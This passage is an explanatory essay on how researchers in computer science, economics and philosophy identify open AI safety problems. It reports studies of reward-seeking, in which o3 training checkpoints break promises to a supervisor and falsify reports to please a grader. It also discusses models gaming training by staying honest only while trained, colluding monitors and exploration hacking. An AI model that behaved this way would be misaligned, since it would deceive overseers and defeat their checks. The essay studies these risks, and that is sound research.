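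The claim that the game rewards correct answers has a different gap, the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater offers a long argument for a false conclusion, with an error hidden among dozens of plausible steps. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong. In terms of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take, the dishonest debater can build such an argument in polynomial time while the honest one needs exponential time to refute it, so the game would reward lying. For example, if building an argument of length n took n² computational steps and refuting it took 2ⁿ, an argument of length 60 would take 3,600 steps to build and about a billion billion to refute.

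To get around this, the institute was working on a new version called prover-estimator debate, for which it had proofs it had not yet published. It expected that a solution might hold only for stable arguments, in which a small error in one part doesn't overturn the whole. Much ordinary reasoning isn't stable. For example, if a debater misdescribes the question at the start, the rest of the argument is useless.

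Human judges may also be consistently wrong about certain topics. The team wants a debate protocol that works even if people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions. A commenter on the agenda objected that if you model people in enough detail, every error looks systematic, which makes the problem as large as alignment itself. In reply, the institute's side proposed a protocol that checks whether errors on those questions could change the final answer, and reports uncertainty if they could. This still requires strong assumptions about people, though weaker ones than assuming that their mistakes are random.

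The remaining two claims fail in related ways. A deployed system meets inputs unlike those in its training, which is the distributional shift problem from 2016. Continued training during use can help, but it won't make the system perfectly honest. The mathematical guarantees provide at best a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. With an ε of 0.1%, a system that answers a million questions gets a thousand wrong. Standard learning theory assumes these errors are scattered at random, in which case most probably won't matter, but a capable and hostile system could choose which questions to get wrong.

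The method appeals to specialists partly because they can work on one problem without accepting the larger argument. A complexity theorist, for example, can study obfuscated arguments without any opinion about human extinction. The team thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. It has also drawn up a similar list for economists, and it funds outside work through grants. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* restates several alignment concerns for learning theorists, treating misspecified rewards, failed oversight and hostile prompts as cases where a model does well on its training measure and then acts unsafely in other situations.

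Some of these gaps were known before the safety case. The team says its categories of problem aren't new, and it credits earlier experiments on debate with revealing the obfuscated-arguments problem. The safety case adds a specification of exactly what the solver has to prove and what the solver may assume. For example, the team has isolated the task of finding the inputs that would make a model misbehave, which it calls eliciting bad contexts. Interpretability researchers can work on that task without having to decode an entire network, while the people designing debates assume for now that someone else will solve it.

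### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Computer scientists identify some open problems when a model behaves unexpectedly. While training its o3 model to be more capable, OpenAI found that in some scenarios the model reasoned at length about how someone might be testing or grading it. By the end of that training, the reasoning had become so convoluted that researchers struggled to answer simple questions about it, such as whether the model thought it was being tested.

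This is worrying because good behavior can have more than one cause. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently on other inputs. A model that tries to do what its developers intend will look identical to one that tries to please its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking, and try to measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes to match.

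The researchers couldn't simply tell the model what the grader wanted, because models recognize this as a test. One model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that. So the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is extra training on thousands of invented documents that treat a false claim as common knowledge. The claims concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. In one invented transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's leadership treats double quotes as a matter of core values.

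Early attempts failed in an instructive way. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When its documents described a European law in favor of a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A change in behavior therefore didn't reveal whom the model was trying to please. The solution was to put two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotes and the developers prefer double quotes, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

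gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate of single quotes when the developers want them

If the gap is positive, the model sides with the grader. A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so for most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't.

Højmark and colleagues then checked the instrument on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model and to an existing lean toward the grader. That may well be right, but they arrived at this explanation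 after seeing the results, and it means that the size of a gap is less reliable than a change in it.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from successive stages of o3's training. Three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions for each gave 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in total. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence was greater at later checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. The gap between authorities changed comparatively little when neither was the grader, as with users against leadership. This comparison is the study's best evidence because it makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents of all kinds. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and inconsistent on the other two.

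The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The documents now described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that insists on honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could only complete its assignment by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the grader was described as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when the grader was described as rewarding honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of breaking the promise were therefore about 68 times as high with the completion-rewarding grader late in training, but only about twice as high early on. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

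The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at about the same rate before it saw any of the documents, so telling the model that lying is rewarded doesn't explain the 87%. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader valued honesty. Learning that the company's leaders valued honesty made very little difference, which is perhaps the more disturbing result. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

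Models trained to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published copies from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. This was one person's attempt during a training course, and the two models were trained differently, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning reliably produces reward-seeking, and it changes the question from whether training has this effect to which kinds of training do.

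*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offered a mostly verbal account, in which training strengthens a pattern of reasoning to the extent that the pattern leads to rewarded behavior, and patterns that were likelier at the outset have an advantage. *Physics of RL* turned a similar idea into a toy model. If training covers a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind earns reward only there, while reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants, earns reward on all hundred. Reward-seeking could therefore start out very rare in the model and still win if training was varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start always raised the variety it needed by about the same factor.

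Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If the prediction holds up, developers have a problem, because they also use varied training to make models broadly useful.

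In less than a year, Apollo Research went from calling for a "science of scheming" (scheming is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want) to having a measurement, and then a theory with predictions that others can test. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes this as a deliberate move beyond just detecting scheming. The December framework had coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research as well as Apollo, but a note attributes the wider research agenda to the Apollo authors alone, which suggests that the coauthors agreed more readily on the mathematics than on which problems matter most.

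### Lists by committee

Governments and funders usually want a list of open problems that more than one laboratory endorses. On April 26, 2025, Singapore brought together over 100 researchers, officials and company staff to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The participants came from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the result a "living document", and a second meeting on May 18 and 19, 2026 produced a successor.

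Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Three lead writers coordinated the text, and the 14-member steering committee included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, along with representatives of a Singapore government agency and of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed as individuals, as did staff from the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes. The list of priorities has practical weight that no single team's agenda could have, because its contributors include people who build the models the research is meant to make safe and people who will have to check those models.

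The first list had three parts: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 list added a fourth, societal resilience, because the contributors concluded from the growing number of incidents that prevention alone wasn't working. They also gave more attention to models that anyone can download and models that can detect when someone is testing them.

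Most of the entries aren't open problems in the strict sense. "Harder cyber capability evaluations" is a sensible request, but no result would count as solving it. The format also favors subjects that rivals can agree on without hurting their own position. The contributors argue that shared research benefits everyone with little or no competitive disadvantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. A question is much less likely to get through a process like this if its answer would imply that one company should slow down.

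In some areas, the contributors doubt that a lack of research is the problem. On child sexual abuse images, for example, they judge the science to be fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't remove. Computer scientists can do only a limited amount about that obstacle. The contributors add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

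### Problems that are easy to reach

All these ways of finding problems share the weakness that researchers pick what they can make progress on. Amodei and colleagues said openly that they wanted problems ready for experiment. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* calls finding concrete work that people can do today a central challenge, because the dangers it addresses belong to a future world transformed by AI. Højmark and colleagues chose coding styles partly because they are quick to measure.

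UK AISI thinks researchers who can't tell which problem is most critical drift toward whatever is theoretically appealing or easy to test. It proposed the safety-case method partly to correct this. Writing out the whole safety argument should reveal important gaps, even ones nobody would enjoy working on. Yet the team chose to begin with honesty partly because it seemed more tractable than the rest of alignment. The team also warns that tasks on which people can easily check an AI's work may be unusually easy for alignment methods, and so hide the failures that matter.

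Researchers sometimes have to start with an easier version of a problem, and this isn't always a mistake. In one paper, a study of quotation marks led to a test of broken promises, and the researchers would have had much less reason to believe the second result without the first. But if researchers stop at the easier version, they could spend years perfecting measurements of programming style and learn nothing about what a model does when it has a real opportunity to escape supervision.

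Problems drawn from a safety case can also lose their value if the proposal fails. One problem on the institute's list is whether a proof about prover-estimator debate could work with less accurate probability estimates from the prover. If debate doesn't work, hardly anyone will need the answer. Research on exploration hacking, in which a model avoids useful moves during training, is more likely to stay useful because the problem affects any method based on reinforcement learning. The commenter who raised the point about human error didn't expect debate to succeed, but was glad that the exercise had still produced problems of wider use. Funders could reasonably give priority to the problems whose solutions would help the most proposals.

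### When a machine can supply the proof

AI systems now solve well-posed mathematical problems, including famous ones that had gone unsolved for generations. If all that's missing is a theorem about debate, an AI system may be able to prove it in days. The quality of the question therefore matters more than it did when the institute published its list in 2025.

Some of the entries are ready for such a system. For example, the institute would like someone to prove or refute a conjecture from ARC, a theoretical alignment group, which holds roughly that a very surprising regularity in a computation must have an explanation that one can check. But the team also warned that many of its entries weren't yet concrete enough to work on. In three of the seven theoretical problems that it drew from debate, most of the task is to formalize something: honesty, the difference between deliberate and accidental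 mistakes, and a way of searching for solutions that leaves a hostile model no room to choose a harmful one.

Defining honesty is an example of work that is hard to hand over to AI systems. The institute's version of debate rewards correct answers, but a person can be honest and mistaken, so a definition of honesty ought to require less than correctness. A good definition might also make the guarantees easier to prove. An AI system could quickly propose many definitions and prove theorems about each. A proof checker could confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that any definition describes what people mean by honesty. Proving theorems from a bad definition would be worse than admitting the gap, because a developer might rely on the result. The institute makes the related point that AI systems doing alignment research could be entirely honest and still be wrong.

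"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) presents "negative side effects" as an area for research and doesn't state a conjecture, so it is hard to say what a solution would look like. Progress so far has come from narrower versions of the problem, such as how to get a robot across a grid without doing anything irreversible. Each of these leaves out most of what made the original problem worrying.

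Progress on experimental problems is usually limited by access to human participants or to models. To learn whether people can judge debates well, and how best to ask them, the institute needs participants and careful trials. The reward-seeking study needed intermediate checkpoints of o3 from a training run inside OpenAI. An outsider with a good question about that run can't investigate it without the company's help and has to use an open model like Olmo 3, where the answer may differ.

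## How economists identify open problems

Many of economists' open problems start from a theorem instead of a training run, so economists need less from AI companies than computer scientists do. If one of the theorem's assumptions holds for human employees but fails for AI systems, the conclusion may fail too, and someone has to work out what replaces it. In this work, the AI system is the economic agent, the party with goals whose choices the theory tries to predict. Other economists treat companies and whole societies as the agents, and ask how much danger people should accept in return for growth, or how much they should pay for safety.

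### Not knowing what an employee can do

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone (the agent) to act in the interest of the party who delegated the task (the principal). Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a principal who knows some of the things the agent could do but may not have thought of others, and who judges each contract by its worst possible result. Carroll proved that the best contract for this principal is linear, meaning the agent gets a fixed share of whatever they produce. The proof assumes that neither side minds risk and that the agent has limited liability, so the principal can't collect money from them when things go badly.

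A made-up example shows why a fixed share protects the principal. A shop owner pays the manager a third of the takings. The owner knows one way to run the shop, which brings in $9,000 a month on average and costs the manager $1,000 in effort, leaving the manager $2,000 ahead. The manager may know other methods, but will only switch to one that leaves them at least as well off. Because the cost of effort can't be negative, the manager's third must average at least $2,000. The takings therefore average at least $6,000, and the owner keeps at least $4,000 without knowing anything about the other methods.

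AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of problems for economists, points out that this result depends on the assumption that no action, such as corporate sabotage, could severely harm the principal. Suppose the manager also knows a scheme that takes no effort and is equally likely to earn $20,000 or lead to a $1 million lawsuit. The manager's one-third share is worth about $3,300 on average, and the lawsuit costs them nothing, so they take the gamble. The owner loses almost $500,000 on average.

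AISI wants to allow for the possibility that an AI agent takes ruinous actions, and asks for the best mechanism when the principal has to weigh a lower chance of harm against a less useful system. Carroll's method can't be directly extended to this case. If ruin is possible under every contract, every contract has the same worst case, and a principal who looks only at worst cases will never switch the system on. To get a more helpful answer, an economist has to say how likely the ruinous actions are, and Carroll's approach was attractive because it didn't require such guesses.

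The starting point has also changed since Carroll (2015), who compared contracts with fixed terms. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) showed that the principal can do strictly better by picking at random among several linear contracts, if she believes that randomizing protects her against what she doesn't know.

It's also unclear what a "contract" with an AI system is. The nearest thing to pay is the reward during training, but Siegmann (2023) notes in *Economics and AI Risk* that it differs from a wage because developers can change what the AI wants and can only reward it before it does the real work. Siegmann thinks the comparison with contracts, including incomplete ones, illustrates why alignment is hard but had not yet helped anyone solve it. Siegmann's own comparison is with a re-education camp, where prisoners may learn to pretend.

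### Advice from a sender with changeable goals

Information design is the part of economics that studies what people choose to reveal and how others can get them to reveal more. The answers depend heavily on what the sender can do. In cheap-talk models, the sender can say anything without penalty. In verifiable-disclosure models, the sender can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 persuasion model, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to report.

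Persuasion can work even on someone who knows the persuader's strategy. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether each of its new programs is safe to release. Only 30 in every 100 are safe, and the company releases a program if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The AI's goal is to get every program released. If it reported honestly, the company would release 30. Instead, it approves all 30 safe programs and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. An approved program is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the company releases all 60, even if it knows the AI's rule. AISI asks whether a receiver, such as the company, could get more information by restricting the form of messages, and how far the results of this model of persuasion depend on its assumptions.

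A human sender in these models has fixed goals, but reinforcement learning can change an AI's goals in response to what it says. An AI that knows it is in training therefore has a second reason to choose its words carefully. It might report honestly on every program until training ends, to keep its goals intact, and then start approving unsafe ones. Its perfect record of honest advice would give the company very little evidence of how it would behave after training.

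AISI cites work from 2024 that models an AI that can't tell training from real use. The work uses imperfect recall, a device from game theory for players who don't remember whether they have faced a decision before. In a rough version of the reasoning, a successful lie gives the AI 1 point, and losing its goals through retraining takes away 20. The AI will then stay honest as long as it thinks the chance that it is in training is more than 1 in 21. Developers would therefore want tests that the AI can't distinguish from real work, which is a problem when models like o3 reason at length about whether they are being tested.

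Economists have formulas, called proper scoring rules, that give forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Siegmann points out that these rules can fail to do this when the forecast affects the outcome. An AI trained on such a rule could learn to make the world more predictable. For example, it might announce that a bank is 99% likely to fail, and earn a nearly perfect score when frightened depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. AISI lists this as an open problem too, part of which is deciding what to reward in such a case.

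### AI systems dealing with each other

Some safety proposals rely on one AI system to monitor another, and these fail if the two collude. Human conspirators have trouble trusting each other, but AI systems might show each other their code or reasoning, which would make their promises more believable. They might also coordinate without communicating, in ways that people wouldn't recognize as collusion. AISI asks what "independent" has to mean for such a proposal to work. Two copies of one model clearly aren't independent, but it's harder to say whether two models are independent when different companies trained them on much the same text.

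The ability to make binding promises also creates a problem for one of game theory's usual tools, subgame perfect equilibrium, which excludes any threat that a player would regret having to carry out. An AI that can bind itself could make such a threat. Siegmann describes how this could lead to a race to commit. If the first system to commit gets the better deal, each has a reason to commit before it has thought things through, and they may end up with commitments that can't all be kept.

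AI agents that work for different people may have to share a limited resource, such as computing power. This could lead to what economists call the tragedy of the commons, in which each person takes too much from a shared pool because most of the harm falls on others. An agent can contribute to this even if it serves its own user faithfully. Researchers could test whether the usual remedies for overuse, such as quotas and prices, work on simulated agents that share a resource. A single agent serving everyone might also prevent overuse, but outside a simulation somebody would have to control that agent.

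### How much danger is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what a society should do with an AI that makes it rich quickly and might kill everyone. In the simplest version, society chooses T, the number of years to run the AI. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Each year carries a risk of extinction δ, so people survive the whole period with probability e^(−δT). Society picks T to maximize

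expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u, or utility, measures how well off a person is at a given level of consumption, and being dead counts as zero. (Population and discounting multiply the whole expression and don't affect the answer.) One more year of AI brings extra consumption and risks everybody's remaining life. The best time to stop is when the two balance:

v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

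Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, about five times the normal American rate, and an extinction risk of 1% a year. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so society should run the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses value.

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and v = 6 + log(c), with today's consumption set at 1. For v to reach 10, log(c) has to reach 4, which means consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and v = 7c − 1. Now v reaches 10 when c = 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases, so the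 results differ only because of how much people care about getting richer.

If the extinction risk is 2% a year, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and society should never start. The crossover is at 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year, for every level of risk aversion. So in this version of the model, risk aversion affects when to stop but not whether to start. Whether to start depends on the extinction risk, a number Jones calls "completely made up" when choosing between 1% and 2%.

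A second version avoids this choice by calculating the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking, which readers can compare with their own estimate of the risk. It also allows for a "singularity", in which AI makes consumption infinite overnight. With a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so even infinite consumption would raise it only from 6 today to 7. Someone choosing between infinite consumption and today's standard of living forever should therefore refuse any risk above 1 in 7. But the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, and at Jones's discount and death rates that growth would deliver half of the gain anyway. This lowers the cutoff to 1 in 14, or about 7%.

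In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study AI that could do all economically valuable work and take over decisions from people. They break the probability of doom into the probabilities that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), and that it either has the wrong goals from the outset (p₃) or starts with the right goals but can't be corrected when they later go wrong (p₄).

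p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

This allows extinction to come long after the takeover. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone if it took at least 42 years to do so. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the planner would require at least 379 years.

The largest one-time risks that the two models would accept are as follows.

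| What AI brings | Logarithmic utility, or very close to it | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| Jones: 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% |
| Jones: infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| Jones: infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95% | 30% |
| Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth | 45% | 0.001% |

The last figure is thousands of times smaller than any of Jones's, although the risk aversion is the same. Most of the gap comes from the value placed on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner's utility function in this case is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and their results imply a starting c of about 47,000. People would then already have 99.998% of the maximum possible utility, and a year of life would be worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption. Jones's figure is 6 times. Using Jones's value in their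 formula raises the tolerable risk to about 8%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would build such AI only if it were almost completely safe, but that conclusion depends more on the high value they imply for a year of life than on risk aversion.

Jones's results also change a lot if AI helps people live longer. Halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk to nearly 30% even for cautious people, because longer lives, unlike extra wealth, don't lose their value as people get more of them. This effect grows as the planner cares more about the future, and the tolerable risk rises above 90% if the planner hardly discounts the future. Jones illustrates this with a world where the same number of people are born each year and AI raises their lifespan from 100 years to 200. A planner who adds up everyone's years would accept a 50% chance of extinction for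 this gain.

Many people would reject that bargain. Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of the model, added pauses, but its writer later found an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases that the first version missed.

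### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will build advanced AI. People divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk, and the risk comes due once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

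s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × extinction risk × value of life

The share of income that people should spend on safety is roughly the effectiveness of that spending times the risk times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies use about $10 million per life, and consumption per person is $56,000 a year, so a life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, people should spend nearly 2% of their income on safety (0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%).

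The full model gives much larger figures. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This estimate puts no weight on future generations. Including as many future people as are alive now raises the share to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The average share was 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing.

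The model's baseline result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Spending a year's GDP on safety would lower the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point (half of half of 1%). At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which do about 40% more good than the average dollar, would cost more than they are worth, so on these numbers people should spend nothing. The model appears to count ten years of benefits from safety spending but only one year of costs.

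Counting the cost for all ten years has the same effect in the formula as dividing the risk by ten. Spending 15.8% of GDP then corresponds to an extinction risk of about 10%, a 5% risk justifies a little over 8%, and below a risk of roughly 2.4% the best amount is zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably much too high as well. These figures come from the March 2025 version, but *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek wrote as editors of the published collection, still gives a baseline of around 16%.

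Jones's broader case for spending still holds if the risk is high enough. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk, though not necessarily for the next ten years, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk for the coming decade is in that range, the corrected formula still gives a very large safety budget. At 1%, which Jones presents as the cautious assumption, the selfish case for spending disappears unless spending reduces risk more effectively than the baseline assumes.

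Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is the most the planner would pay to eliminate that risk. It doesn't show how much to spend on safety, because spending doesn't affect the risk in their model. They conclude that the world is spending far too little on safety research. That may be true, but it depends on how much the research would reduce the risk, which their model doesn't estimate.

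### Agendas for economists

AISI's list is the most precise of the agendas available to economists. Many of its entries name a theorem or a model, and some name the assumption that fails. An economist who has never read anything about AI could start on the Carroll problem within a week. But the list is much narrower than the subject. It is almost entirely about the AI system as a strategic player, and has no entries on competition between companies or on what governments should do.

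Siegmann's agenda covers both. On the government side, Siegmann asks when society should ban a kind of AI, how to enforce rules in countries that don't believe in the danger, and whether AI suffers from a special market failure because people can use it for good or harm. Siegmann finds that AI involves more companies than nuclear technology, is much easier to copy, and poses a vaguer threat. But Siegmann also notes that people can do good or harm too, and nobody concludes that the labor market has failed. "Dual use" is a common argument for controlling AI, but it isn't obvious what the argument is, so this objection is a good example of what economists can add.

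Siegmann also proposes evaluating a method of training AI by listing the goals the system might end up with, estimating the probability of each, and working out what each would be worth to the developer and to everyone else. If a likely goal harms outsiders, the developer won't fully account for that harm. If a safe method costs too much, developers won't use it unless regulation forces them to. The calculation combines a technical choice with an economic one, but nobody yet has the probabilities it requires.

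*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) covers AI whose effect on the economy would rival that of the industrial revolution. Safety risks are one of its nine "Grand Challenges", and others include growth, income distribution and human well-being. In an earlier draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, two of the 16 main questions are about safety. One is how to balance the benefits of AI against its risks, and the other is what economists can contribute to alignment. These two questions are topics more than open problems, since it's hard to imagine a result that would settle either.

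The draft describes races at three levels. Researchers hurry to advance their careers, laboratories to release products before their rivals, and countries to get ahead of other countries. At each level, those who hurry benefit, while a much larger group shares the danger. Economists have dealt with many externalities of this form, and they know that a remedy at one level can fail at the next. For instance, a national tax on risky development does not address a race between countries.

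The 2026 guide *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* is for people choosing what to work on. It recommends that economists first decide how much they care about future generations and about inequality, because the answers affect which problems matter most. It then covers misaligned AI, conflict between AI agents, the gradual loss of human influence, and the concentration of power. One of its suggested questions is what liability rules should apply when a company publishes a model that anyone can download, since the company can't take it back. Many of the suggestions come from other lists (the Carroll problem appears again, as a priority), and the guide labels a few as written by a language model. Questions about the economics of AI risk have become quite easy to produce, but answers are scarcer. The guide does mention some, including a 2026 paper by Dworczak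 and Smolin on when an AI adviser can be useful even if it might be misaligned.

The guide also suggests a reason economists have neglected catastrophe. They like to study trade-offs, and an outcome in which everyone dies is an extreme case that may be hard to publish on. The best counterexample is the growth model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), published in *American Economic Review: Insights*. But Jones got catastrophe into a journal by framing it as a trade-off, so the example partly supports the guide's point.

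### Probabilities without data

A fair objection to these models is that their precise mathematics rests on guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no past human extinctions to count. A news report in DT Next describes the inputs to Jones's spending paper as estimates, "or guesstimates", of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Growiec and Prettner collect expert estimates ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). They also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the risk of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 at about 8%. They caution that forecasters can safely predict survival because nobody would be left to collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

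Jones also had doubts, and at first thought the question of how much to spend was too open-ended for standard economics. One reply is to calculate a cutoff, as Jones's second growth model does, so that the model doesn't need a probability of extinction. Another is to run the model with many values and see which conclusions hold across them. The 2025 collection's editors make a more general defense. They told contributors to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what follows, arguing that a scenario with some chance of happening and such large consequences deserves rigorous analysis.

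These are good reasons to build the models, but the models are still not much use for setting policy. People can use a cutoff to make a decision only if they agree whether the risk is above or below it. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's cutoffs lie between about 5% and 30%, and expert estimates of the risk fall on both sides of that range. The simulations have a similar weakness, because Jones had to choose the range of risks. Raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10% increases the average share of GDP from 8.1% to 20.7%.

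The models are more useful for identifying what people disagree about. Two economists who argue over whether to slow AI down may agree about the danger but disagree about whether AI will cure diseases, and in Jones's model that disagreement can matter more than one about the danger. The models also depend on how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk, which has had much less attention than the probability of extinction. Jones had no data for this either, and assumed in the simulations that spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk. Economists have a better chance of improving this estimate, at least for dangers less extreme than extinction. For example, they could compare what different safety grants have achieved, or measure how much a given amount of monitoring reduces the harm that AI agents do in tests.

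## How philosophers identify open problems

Economists need a probability of extinction for their models of AI catastrophe, and philosophers have argued for years about whether there is good reason to think that probability is high. Philosophers identify open problems in three main ways: they clarify concepts that other researchers use loosely, they write out arguments as lists of premises so that each weak premise becomes a question, and they ask what AI systems ought to do and by whose standards.

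### Agents, goals and intentions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, calls the field's concepts "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined". One example is "agent". A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but hardly anyone would say it wants to. A language model that books flights looks more like something with a goal, and philosophers disagree about whether it has one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report that some hold that current language models are full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more cautious approach, the intentional stance, which treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever that helps to predict its behavior. Researchers can then test when such predictions work without first settling whether the system wants anything.

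Many arguments about dangerous AI start from what an agent with a fixed goal would do. If a model is closer to a set of habits that appear in some situations and not others, those arguments may not apply to it.

"Intention" causes a similar problem, because alignment usually means doing what people intend. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that an intention could be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If people choose among these after something has gone wrong, they can call almost any harm "unintended". Großmann prefers negligence law's approach, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. This approach helps less with unwritten limits like the one in the Philadelphia case.

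### The case that AI would seek power

Philosophers have done some of their most detailed work on the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The number of open questions they find in it depends on how they state it. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post by a coauthor of a philosophy paper on the subject, reduces the argument to two premises: superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. These premises imply only that a superintelligence might have a goal that conflicts with human existence, not how likely that is.

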